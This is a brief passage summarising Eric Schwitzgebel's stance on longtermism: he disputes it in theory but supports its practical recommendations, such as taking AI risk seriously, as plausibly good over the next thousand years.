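Schwitzgebel disagrees with longtermists less in practice than in theory. He thinks the measures they recommend, such as taking the risks of AI seriously, are plausibly good over the next thousand years, and he supports them for that reason.
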